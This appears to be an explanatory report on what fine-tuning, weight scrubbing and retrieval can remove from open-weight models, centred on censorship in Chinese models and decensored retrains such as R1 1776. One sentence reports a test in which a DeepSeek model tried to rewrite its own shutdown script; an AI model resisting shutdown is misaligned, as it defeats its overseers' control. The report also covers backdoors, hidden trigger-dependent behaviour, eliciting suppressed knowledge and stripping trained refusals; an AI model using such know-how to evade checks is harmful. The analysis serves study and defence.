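# Fine-tuning, weight scrubbing and retrieval for open AI models in sensitive deployments: what they remove and what they leave

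## What does an organisation inherit when it runs someone else's open model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies, public agencies and armed forces use these models when they do not want to send their documents through another firm's servers, and some run them on networks with no internet connection. The base developer is the organisation that trained and released the model, and the adopter is the organisation that runs it for its own purposes. Adopters usually adapt the model before using it, and often hope that this will also remove things the base developer left in, such as political censorship or a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase.

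An interior ministry, invented for this example, wants an assistant to search, summarise and draft documents on a closed network. Its engineers chose a Chinese model because it scores well and is free to download. Much of the public argument is about Chinese models, but the technical points also apply to American or French ones.

### What training puts into the weights

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses its weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the model can do is spread across billions of weights. The file the ministry downloads contains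 these numbers rather than a list of facts or rules, and nobody can tell what each number does by reading the file.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in which developers set these numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. In post-training, a much smaller stage, the developer shows the model chosen examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalises the rest. This stage produces most of what users notice as the model's character, including its tone and its habit of refusing certain requests.

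### Why the training data stays behind

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not require the training data. The ministry could run its assistant without that data, so a developer can leave it out and still release a usable model.

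Most open-weight releases disclose little about their pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 27 of them against 24 yes-or-no disclosure requirements. The average release met about five and the best met ten. Twenty-three stated how much data was used, but only five adequately described how the developer had acquired it, and none supplied the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Fully open models, such as the OLMo family, disclose more, and the 14 releases of this kind in the audit met between 14 and 18 requirements. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

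*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30 points out of 100. It concluded that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, because no outside pressure forces it. Copyright litigation probably gives companies a further reason to withhold information.

If the assistant behaves oddly, the ministry's engineers cannot search its training data for the documents that caused the behaviour.

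### Three ways to adapt a model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps a few thousand of the ministry's own letters paired with good summaries. It changes the model's weights, but a form that takes less compute, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix.

Weight scrubbing also changes the weights, with the aim of removing a behaviour or some knowledge. In a weight edit, an engineer calculates a change that weakens one behaviour and applies it without a training run. In unlearning, the engineer trains the model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest.

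Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes only the model's input. For each question, a search program finds relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can use it when answering. The model itself is unchanged and behaves as it did before if the search is switched off.

"Weight scrubbing" has no settled meaning, and a ministry that reads the phrase in a sales brochure should ask what the seller did. The verb has a strict origin. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, worked on small image-recognition networks and asked for a procedure S that changes the weights w so thoroughly that no inspection could tell the result from a network that had never seen the data in question. As a formula:

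KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ) = 0

Here D is the full training data, Dᵣ is the same data minus the part to forget, and S₀ is a procedure that does not use the forgotten part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. Adding enough random noise to every weight can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but this also ruins the model, so the difficulty is to forget one thing and keep everything else.

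Nobody adapting a large language model meets that standard in practice. In this report, the term covers weight edits and unlearning, whatever they achieve.

### Five things that come with the download

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) divides what a fine-tuned model inherits from its ancestor into five categories: what it knows, how it reads, how it thinks, what cannot be seen, and whose it is. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that builds its own language models, so has an interest in making adapted foreign models look bad. The list is still useful, and most of it rests on other people's research.

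A model's knowledge comes overwhelmingly from pretraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and add that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once learned. A ministry that runs someone else's open model inherits grammar, law and chemistry that it could never have afforded to teach, along with repealed statutes and old online claims about its own officials.

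An organisation also inherits the model's tokenizer, which is easy to overlook. Câmara counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights across 31 languages. The Vietnamese text took 1.47 times as many tokens as the English with the tokenizer of Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model, and 4.07 times as many with that of DeepSeek-V3. For Hindi, the ratios were 5.15 with Qwen 2.5 and 2.97 with DeepSeek-V3. A ministry with its own machines pays no fee per token, but more tokens take more computing time, and less of a long file fits into the model's input at once. Replacing the tokenizer requires retraining the layer of weights that receives the tokens. The figures come from one legal text and from tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024, so a count on the ministry's own documents would be a better guide than this ranking.

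The most publicised things an organisation inherits are the model's associations and opinions. Câmara traces them to the mix of pretraining data, but that is only part of the explanation for a Chinese model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), points out that China's content rules shape a developer's work from data collection through fine-tuning. The repair therefore depends on the stage at which a subject was suppressed. If the model absorbed the subject and post-training taught it to avoid it, an adopter may be able to bring the subject back. If the developer filtered the subject out before pretraining, the adopter has to supply it.

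"What cannot be seen" includes memorised passages of training text, which outsiders can sometimes extract, and backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring at best, because outsiders can check so little. Odd conditional behaviour also need not be deliberate. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports a finding by the company Hirundo that the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder varies with the client named in its instructions. Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model, and nobody had replicated the result by 1 November.

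An organisation may also inherit changes made by someone other than the base developer. Many firms and volunteers compress, fine-tune and repackage popular models. Longpre and colleagues found that one repackager, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains like this give any single participant a chance to insert something unnoticed. A careful ministry would therefore want to know who produced its copy.

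The original model's licence also binds any derivative, and terms vary among models described as "open". Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to begin its name with "Llama". Meinhardt and colleagues compare several Chinese releases. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a grant of patent rights, while DeepSeek-R1 uses the MIT licence, which does not. Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A ministry is unlikely to reach either threshold, but it should still read the terms for the exact version it downloads, since Alibaba limited two sizes of the earlier Qwen 2.5 to research use.

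Câmara claims more broadly that fine-tuning leaves all these decisive properties in place. This is plainly true of the licence and nearly true of the tokenizer. Experiments have to settle whether it is true of opinions and hidden behaviour, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as removing them.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose the model learned the minister's home address from an old newspaper during pretraining. The ministry's engineers fine-tune it on examples of an assistant refusing to give out private addresses. When staff ask for the address, the assistant declines, and the engineers mark the problem as fixed. A month later, someone asks it to lay out a formal letter to the minister at home, and it fills in the street and house number.

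The training had suppressed the address, so the model didn't give it in ordinary use. Removal would have left nothing in the weights from which the address could easily be recovered. The two look the same from the outside until somebody asks in the right way. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found the same pattern in real models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave true ones, so the facts were still in the weights.

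The ministry cannot simply delete the address from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model does not keep each record in a place where it can be erased, as a database does. The benchmark for removal is to take the offending document out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. The ministry cannot do this, because it does not have the training data and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

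Even retraining a model without a given document guarantees only that the document had no influence on the weights, not that the model won't produce similar content. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could drop every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like him from everything else it has learned. Ideas spread over thousands of documents are harder to target than a single record. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, adds that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, at some risk to its usefulness, and presents suppression as the more practical choice. Suppression can also work outside the weights, for instance through a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

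Suppression may be enough for an assistant that only cooperative staff use. It protects less well if a user has a reason to try to get around it, someone later fine-tunes the model again, or a copy of the weights leaves the organisation.

### What being offline settles

When the ministry runs the model on its own machines, prompts and documents do not reach the base developer, provided that the software around the model opens no connection of its own. People who use a Chinese developer's app or hosted service generally put their data under that company's control, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that running the model locally, or with a trusted provider, reduces the risk significantly. The base developer also cannot alter or withdraw a copy that the ministry already holds.

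None of this changes how the model behaves. The same weights give the same kinds of answers on an offline machine as in a data centre in Hangzhou. Graham Webster, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, notes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that some political discipline is already in the weights at release. A backdoor can also work without a network connection, because its trigger can arrive in a document that the ministry itself gives the model.

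The offline adopter is worse off in one respect, because the download contains only the model and not the filters and monitors that surround it in a commercial chatbot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters running and 40% of the time without them. The ministry has to build any such protection itself. It also has to fetch and install later fixes, which on a closed network means that somebody has to carry them in.

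### What the ministry might want gone

With the model installed, the engineers draw up a list.

- Refusals and false statements on subjects that Chinese rules restrict.
- Slanted wording in summaries of foreign news. Staff will notice a refusal at once, but may never notice a loaded adjective.
- Refusals that come from ordinary safety training. An interior ministry handles police files on explosives and drugs, and an assistant that will not summarise them is of little use.
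- Any backdoor, though nobody can say whether there is one or what would trigger it.
- Memorised personal details about citizens and staff. In the European Union a person can demand erasure of personal data, and lawyers are still debating how that right applies to a trained model.
- Detailed knowledge of, say, how to make a nerve agent, if no user of the assistant needs it.
- Out-of-date law. Retrieval can put the current statute in front of the model, but the old one stays in the weights.
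- A tokenizer that handles the national language badly, and licence terms the legal department dislikes. The sensible remedy for both is to choose a different model before the work starts.

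## Can fine-tuning remove political censorship?

The ministry's list began with refusals and false statements on subjects that Chinese rules restrict, followed by slanted wording. Several research groups have counted refusals, which are easier to count than false statements or slanted wording.

### How much there is to remove

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and got more facts wrong, but the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports refusal rates of 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for the Western ones.

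In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of the same requests set in different places, because a high refusal rate could just mean that a model tends to refuse political requests in general. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each had three versions, identical except for the city names and the word for the government, which made 216 prompts in all. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

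| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for instance, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. The American models also responded more cautiously about China than about anywhere else, though the difference was much smaller.

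This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison between countries. When Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on political and non-political harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was 18.4 percentage points. This gap could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models.

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%). They refused to help organise even pro-government rallies and petitions in 53.7% of cases. Research on Chinese internet censorship has found the same concern with collective action. A ministry outside China will mostly ask about its own country, so the foreign-country column matters most to it. Its staff are also unlikely to ask for help with a petition.

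Counting refusals also misses answers that avoid the request without refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers did this, compared with 2% in English. AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the coding is still preliminary.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rarely refuses outright. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped the reasoning and produced a stock passage praising China or its policies. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. An audit that searched for "I cannot answer" would have missed these stock passages and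 caught only the other 2.7% of cases.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for omissions by comparing R1's visible reasoning with its final answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors deleted, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. For 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. The final answers tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. The keyword test is crude, because an answer can discuss a subject without naming it, but the 20 unrelated topics used for comparison produced no such cases.

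### Weights or filters?

Qiu and colleagues sent their prompts to DeepSeek's own servers. They got no answer for 12 of the 646 topics, and in four of those cases the server returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". That message probably comes from a filter around the model, which the ministry's copy would not have.

Liu and colleagues also used hosted services for most of their models and counted the services' own blocks as refusals, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the 86.1% would remain on the ministry's machines. Hosting can make a very large difference. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals, while the same model was much stricter on its official website.

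R1 is a different case, since its stock answers also appear in locally run copies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adds evidence from inside a Qwen model. The researchers took the base version of Qwen2.5, before post-training, and trained it on harmless text to reproduce the finished model's activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive questions about China. When they did the same with Meta's Llama 2, questions about China did not stand out. Something in Qwen's post-training therefore treats these subjects differently, whether or not its developers intended this.

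This is fairly good news for an adopter, since it points to the kind of suppression that further training may undo. The ministry's engineers should still test their downloaded copy before planning any training, because published audits of a hosted service may describe a problem that the copy doesn't have.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning starts with example pairs, each made up of a prompt and the answer that the adopter would like to see. Suppose that one prompt is "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the chosen answer begins "In June 1989". The software feeds in the prompt and looks at the probability that the model gives to each token of the chosen answer. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

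L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

The loss is large when the model assigns the chosen answer a low probability. In a hypothetical example, a censored model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I am sorry", and 0.02 to "In", the start of the chosen answer. The first term of the loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises the probability of "In" to 0.50, the term falls to about 0.7.

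To bring the loss down, the software calculates how it would change if each weight w were slightly larger. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is tiny, often around 0.00001. The software repeats the process over batches of examples until the model gives the chosen answers a high probability. The model then usually gives similar answers to similar questions. The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so whether the model learns true or false answers depends on who wrote the examples.

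Preference training uses scores or comparisons, so it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. In one version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each receives a score. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The scores may come from people, but more often come from another model trained to imitate people's judgements.

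Instruction tuning and preference training change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Political post-training is therefore not a filter that can be taken off a neutral model. An adopter who fine-tunes a censored model is adding a third round of training to the same weights, and may disturb other things stored in them.

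A few examples can change a model's behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning exercises and mixed in 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and some questions on other Chinese subjects. Its maths and science scores barely fell. Training a model to answer a few censored questions may likewise lead it to answer others, but the experiment did not test this.

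### The arithmetic of LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. LoRA freezes the weights and trains only its add-ons.

Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters. It has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses

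W′ = W + BA

B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, so the software trains one number for every 128 in the original matrix. The engineer chooses the rank of the add-on, which is 16 here.

The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so a LoRA add-on can change every entry of W, but only through combinations of 16 basic patterns. This is often enough to change a model's tone or its readiness to answer, but is less suited to teaching it many new facts. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The ministry can keep the finished add-on as a separate small file and switch it off for comparison, or add it permanently to W.

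LoRA's largest saving is in memory, because training software usually stores several extra values for every parameter it updates, and LoRA updates fewer parameters. The frozen model still has to fit on the machines, which takes a lot of memory for a model the size of R1, with 671 billion parameters.

### Three retrained models

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to remove Chinese censorship and named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made it. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity trained a classifier to detect text about them in several languages, then used it to select 40,000 prompts. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776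 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company said these were real users' questions, used with permission. Perplexity then produced a factual answer to each, with reasoning written out in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. R1's censored answers nearly always came without reasoning, so the examples probably helped partly by getting the model to reason about these subjects at all.

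Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts. The original R1 censored about 85% of them, and R1 1776 censored none. In an example reported by eWeek, someone asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Microsoft followed in April 2025 with MAI-DS-R1, also built from R1. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples on blocked subjects, in various languages, with answers from R1 itself and Microsoft's internal models. Microsoft also added 110,000 examples of ordinary safety training, which tightened other restrictions. On 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages, the new model answered 99.3%, about 2.2 times as many as the original. Microsoft's figure for R1 1776 on the same prompts was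 99.1%.

Both models are adapted from one that is now nearly two years old. No provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, has served Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, according to the site's *MAI DS R1* listing. A ministry can still download the weights, but if it wants a recent model, it would have to find a newer adaptation or make its own.

In a more recent attempt, Eric Hartford, chief scientist of the American company Lazarus AI, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 2026. Lazarus AI's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B*, the model card for one of the smaller versions, describes the method. Hartford first asked the original model a wide range of sensitive questions and discarded those it already answered acceptably. He fine-tuned the model with LoRA on direct answers to the rest, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. The main reward came from a classifier that estimates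 whether an answer takes the Chinese state's framing or an international one. Other parts of the reward favoured coherent prose, penalised formulaic writing and encouraged the model to keep refusing harmful requests unrelated to politics.

The card reports that biased answers fell from 84.2% to 4.1% overall, from 98.1% to 5.2% on questions that Qwen3.5 had tended to refuse outright, and from 81.4% to 3.8% on those it had tended to sanitise. By the same measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4% overall and ChatGPT-4o 3.1%.

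### Who judged the answers?

All these headline results come from the organisations that did the retraining. Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* says that human annotators and language models judged whether answers were evasive or overly sanitised, but it does not say how the work was divided or how often the two agreed.

Microsoft had an internal language model score each answer from 0 to 4. By that measure, MAI-DS-R1 did 1.3 times as well as R1 1776. But the score reflects whether an answer is relevant to the question, and a relevant answer could still be wrong or one-sided.

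Lazarus AI's model card does not identify the judge used for its benchmark. If the judge was the same classifier that supplied the training reward, the result is much less impressive than it looks, because preference training is very good at producing whatever its scorer rates highly. The card recommends further human evaluation to check for this. It also reports that the classifier is 99.8% accurate, but a classifier can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers from a model trained to score well on it.

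Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on all 10,030 of their prompts and found no refusals or stock answers. For 600 of the prompts, they also compared its answers with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1 by changing the prompt. One OpenAI model rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and another did so in about 58%.

One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1 1776 called him a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto. The AI judge found both claims false, because Qin had become an activist in the late 1970s and had signed the manifesto without helping to write it. AI judges make mistakes, and Naseh and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own cheap method was as good as retraining. The finding is still serious, because a confident false biography is harder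 to notice than a refusal and may do more damage in a ministry's files.

### Did general ability hold?

R1 1776 mostly kept the original R1's performance. On three of four public benchmarks, its scores were within a few tenths of a percentage point of R1's. On the fourth, a set of difficult school mathematics problems called AIME 2024, it scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%. However, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model card for the rival version, reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a test of mathematical reasoning in Chinese. Perplexity's published benchmarks would not have shown this, since they are mostly in English. Such damage would be expected on Lin's account, because training on political questions changes weights that the model also uses for mathematics in the same language.

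Microsoft says its model performed about as well as R1 in general knowledge, reasoning and coding. The extra safety training changed what the model would help with. Hassan and colleagues show it refusing to explain how thieves steal three easily stolen car models, a question that R1 and R1 1776 had answered in outline. Microsoft counts this as an improvement, which it may well be for a public chatbot. But an interior ministry whose police officers write reports about car theft would have replaced one kind of refusal with another.

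Lazarus AI claims in its model card that the Qwen3.5 versions preserve general capabilities, but gives no benchmark scores. Using LoRA and filtering the training prompts should both limit the loss of capabilities. The ministry would have to run its own tests before and after fine-tuning.

### In Chinese, and on other subjects

Fine-tuning that removed censorship only in English would be of limited use to a ministry that wants its assistant to read Chinese newspapers. Even before fine-tuning, R1's censorship varies considerably by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of the Chinese versions, 81.3% of the Korean and 61.2% of the Persian.

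Microsoft tested in 11 languages, but its overall figure of 99.3% could include weak results in one of them. Lazarus AI warns that behaviour may vary between languages and styles of prompt. The best evidence on Chinese comes from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), which tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in Chinese and English. At full numerical precision, the model refused none of ten groups of subjects sensitive in China. When the researchers compressed its weights to 8-bit numbers, which many adopters do to save memory, it refused all ten again. Perplexity's earlier tests had used the uncompressed version, but one of its engineers confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025.

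It is harder to tell how well the training carries over to subjects it did not cover, because none of the three model cards gives a separate score for them. An adopter has to rely on tests by outsiders who chose their prompts without Perplexity's list of 300 subjects, such as Microsoft's test and the set of 10,030 prompts. Both probably overlap heavily with the list, since researchers in this field tend to start with Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang.

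Rager and colleagues came closer to a real test because they used no fixed list of subjects. Their program got a model to name sensitive subjects, checked which ones the model refused to discuss, and used those to find more. It could therefore find subjects that Perplexity's experts had never thought of. In their test, the 70-billion-parameter R1 from which Perplexity's version derives refused to discuss many Chinese subjects. But Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of the same model's answers. The two groups worded and selected their questions differently, which seems to matter a great deal, so an adopter shouldn't rely heavily on any single percentage.

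### One slant for another?

Soon after R1 1776 came out, the Hugging Face user FICON-Team complained in *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China* that the model was more hostile to China than ChatGPT. The user also doubted that the people who collected its data had investigated anything in China. The wider objection is that an American company replaced the Chinese government's position with the US government's and called the result unbiased.

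Fine-tuning pulls a model towards whatever answers its trainers chose, as the loss formula shows. The false biography of Qin Yongmin erred predictably, making a dissident more heroic than he was. Microsoft's announcement contains a milder case. Asked for the pros and cons of population control, the original R1 praised the Chinese government's policies instead of answering. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both listed pros and cons, and both used China's one-child policy as their example of coercion, though the question had not mentioned China. The example is fair, but India also sterilised millions of people in the 1970s, many of them under pressure, and neither answer mentioned that.

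There is also no neutral model to copy. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article in Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The tests are not neutral either. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. A model could pass a question only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and many governments that regularly deal with Taiwan would not meet his standard because they do not recognise it as a state.

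Hartford accepts part of the objection. He calls his target "International Institutional Consensus", meaning widely available historical evidence, international reporting, human rights documentation and academic work. He admits in the model card that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutions' framing, and that the same method could steer a model in other directions.

The best reply to this objection is to separate questions of fact from questions of politics. That soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989 is a fact, and an answer that reports it is better than one that refuses or denies it, whoever paid for the training. Retraining has clearly helped with questions like this. What Taiwan's status ought to be is a political question, on which a ministry has its government's position and may want the assistant to set out others fairly. On such questions, fine-tuning does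 replace one choice with another, but an adopter that does its own fine-tuning can at least make the choice openly and look at the examples, whereas one that downloads R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 has left the choice to an American company.

A sensible test would therefore count how often the model accepts false statements, including both those that flatter the Chinese government and those that discredit it. It would also ask parallel questions about several countries, as Liu and colleagues did with their petitions, to see whether the model had become harsher about one of them.

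### Wording and omission

The retrained models answer nearly all the questions that their makers and outside researchers have asked them. Far fewer people have checked what the answers leave out or how they are worded. Perplexity's judges looked for evasion and sanitising, and Microsoft's scored relevance. Hartford's classifier does measure framing, but only as the probability that an answer sounds like the Chinese state. An answer about Xinjiang could avoid every official phrase and still omit the internment camps.

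The gap matters because the ministry's assistant will spend most of its time summarising documents. Naseh and colleagues had the original, censored R1 summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no sign of censorship in either task. However, they were looking for the refusals and stock answers that R1 gives to direct questions. They could have missed a summary that changed "massacre" to "incident" or left out the paragraph on casualties, so their result does not establish that a ministry that only wants summaries can skip retraining. Finding such changes requires comparing the summary with the original article, and none of the three model cards reports that anybody did this.

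## Does fine-tuning erase old behaviour or cover it?

Compression, which only rounds the weights, brought the refusals back in the smaller version of R1 1776. Rounding could hardly have taught the model which subjects the Chinese government dislikes, so the retraining had probably left the old behaviour in place and covered it with a change that was easily disrupted. Experiments on the internals of other models have often found the same pattern.

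### The wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models small enough to examine internally. They pretrained one model to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, with hardly any practice on "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model did badly on strings without this pattern, so it seems to have kept counting "a" and added one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

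The old ability was still in the model and easy to find. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons (the network's calculating units) made the model better at counting "a" and worse at counting "b". The researchers could also read the number of "a"s from the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those values. Further training on the original task restored the ability in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned it. When pretraining had included more counting of "b", the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

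In a test closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models that write short children's stories to stop using plot twists. One model then used twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen none in pretraining. The researchers next trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. These percentages are rough, since another version rose to 88% and then fell back to 50%, but the original training had clearly not erased what the models had learned about twists.

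In some cases, fine-tuning did change the underlying calculation, when the learning rate was ten times higher and reusing the old task's solution didn't make the new task easier to learn. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

If large models work in a similar way, the post-training that censors a model covers what it learned in pretraining, and the adopter's fine-tuning then covers the censorship.

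### Giving a model its old activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often about 30, each passing its activations to the next. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) used this structure to test how far fine-tuning reaches into much larger models. They ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and the earlier version it came from. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the earlier version's for every token of the prompt and the answer. The remaining fine-tuned layers then produced the output.

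The result is a hybrid. If a model has L layers and the swap happens after layer l, the hybrid consists of

old layers 1 to l, followed by fine-tuned layers l + 1 to L

Sharma and Trivedi repeated the swap at different layers to see how much of the old model was needed to restore the old behaviour. They tested thirteen pairs of models. For six pairs, they compared a base version with its finished, safety-trained version on 100 harmful requests, and an AI judge labelled the answers. The table shows how far refusals fell and how deep in the model the swap had to be to move the refusal rate halfway to the base version's.

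| Finished model | Fall in refusals | Depth of the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | almost to zero | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | almost to zero | 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B | by about half | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | smallest fall (its base version also refuses often) | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | by about half | 75% |
| Tülu-3-8B | by about half | 88% |

Llama-2 normally refused 97 of the 100 requests. After a swap at layer 10 of 32, it refused 28, complied with 34 and produced nonsense for 38. Much of the drop in refusals therefore came from nonsense rather than compliance, but general disruption cannot account for the requests it complied with. When Sharma and Trivedi added random noise of the same size instead, Llama-2 still refused 98% of the requests.

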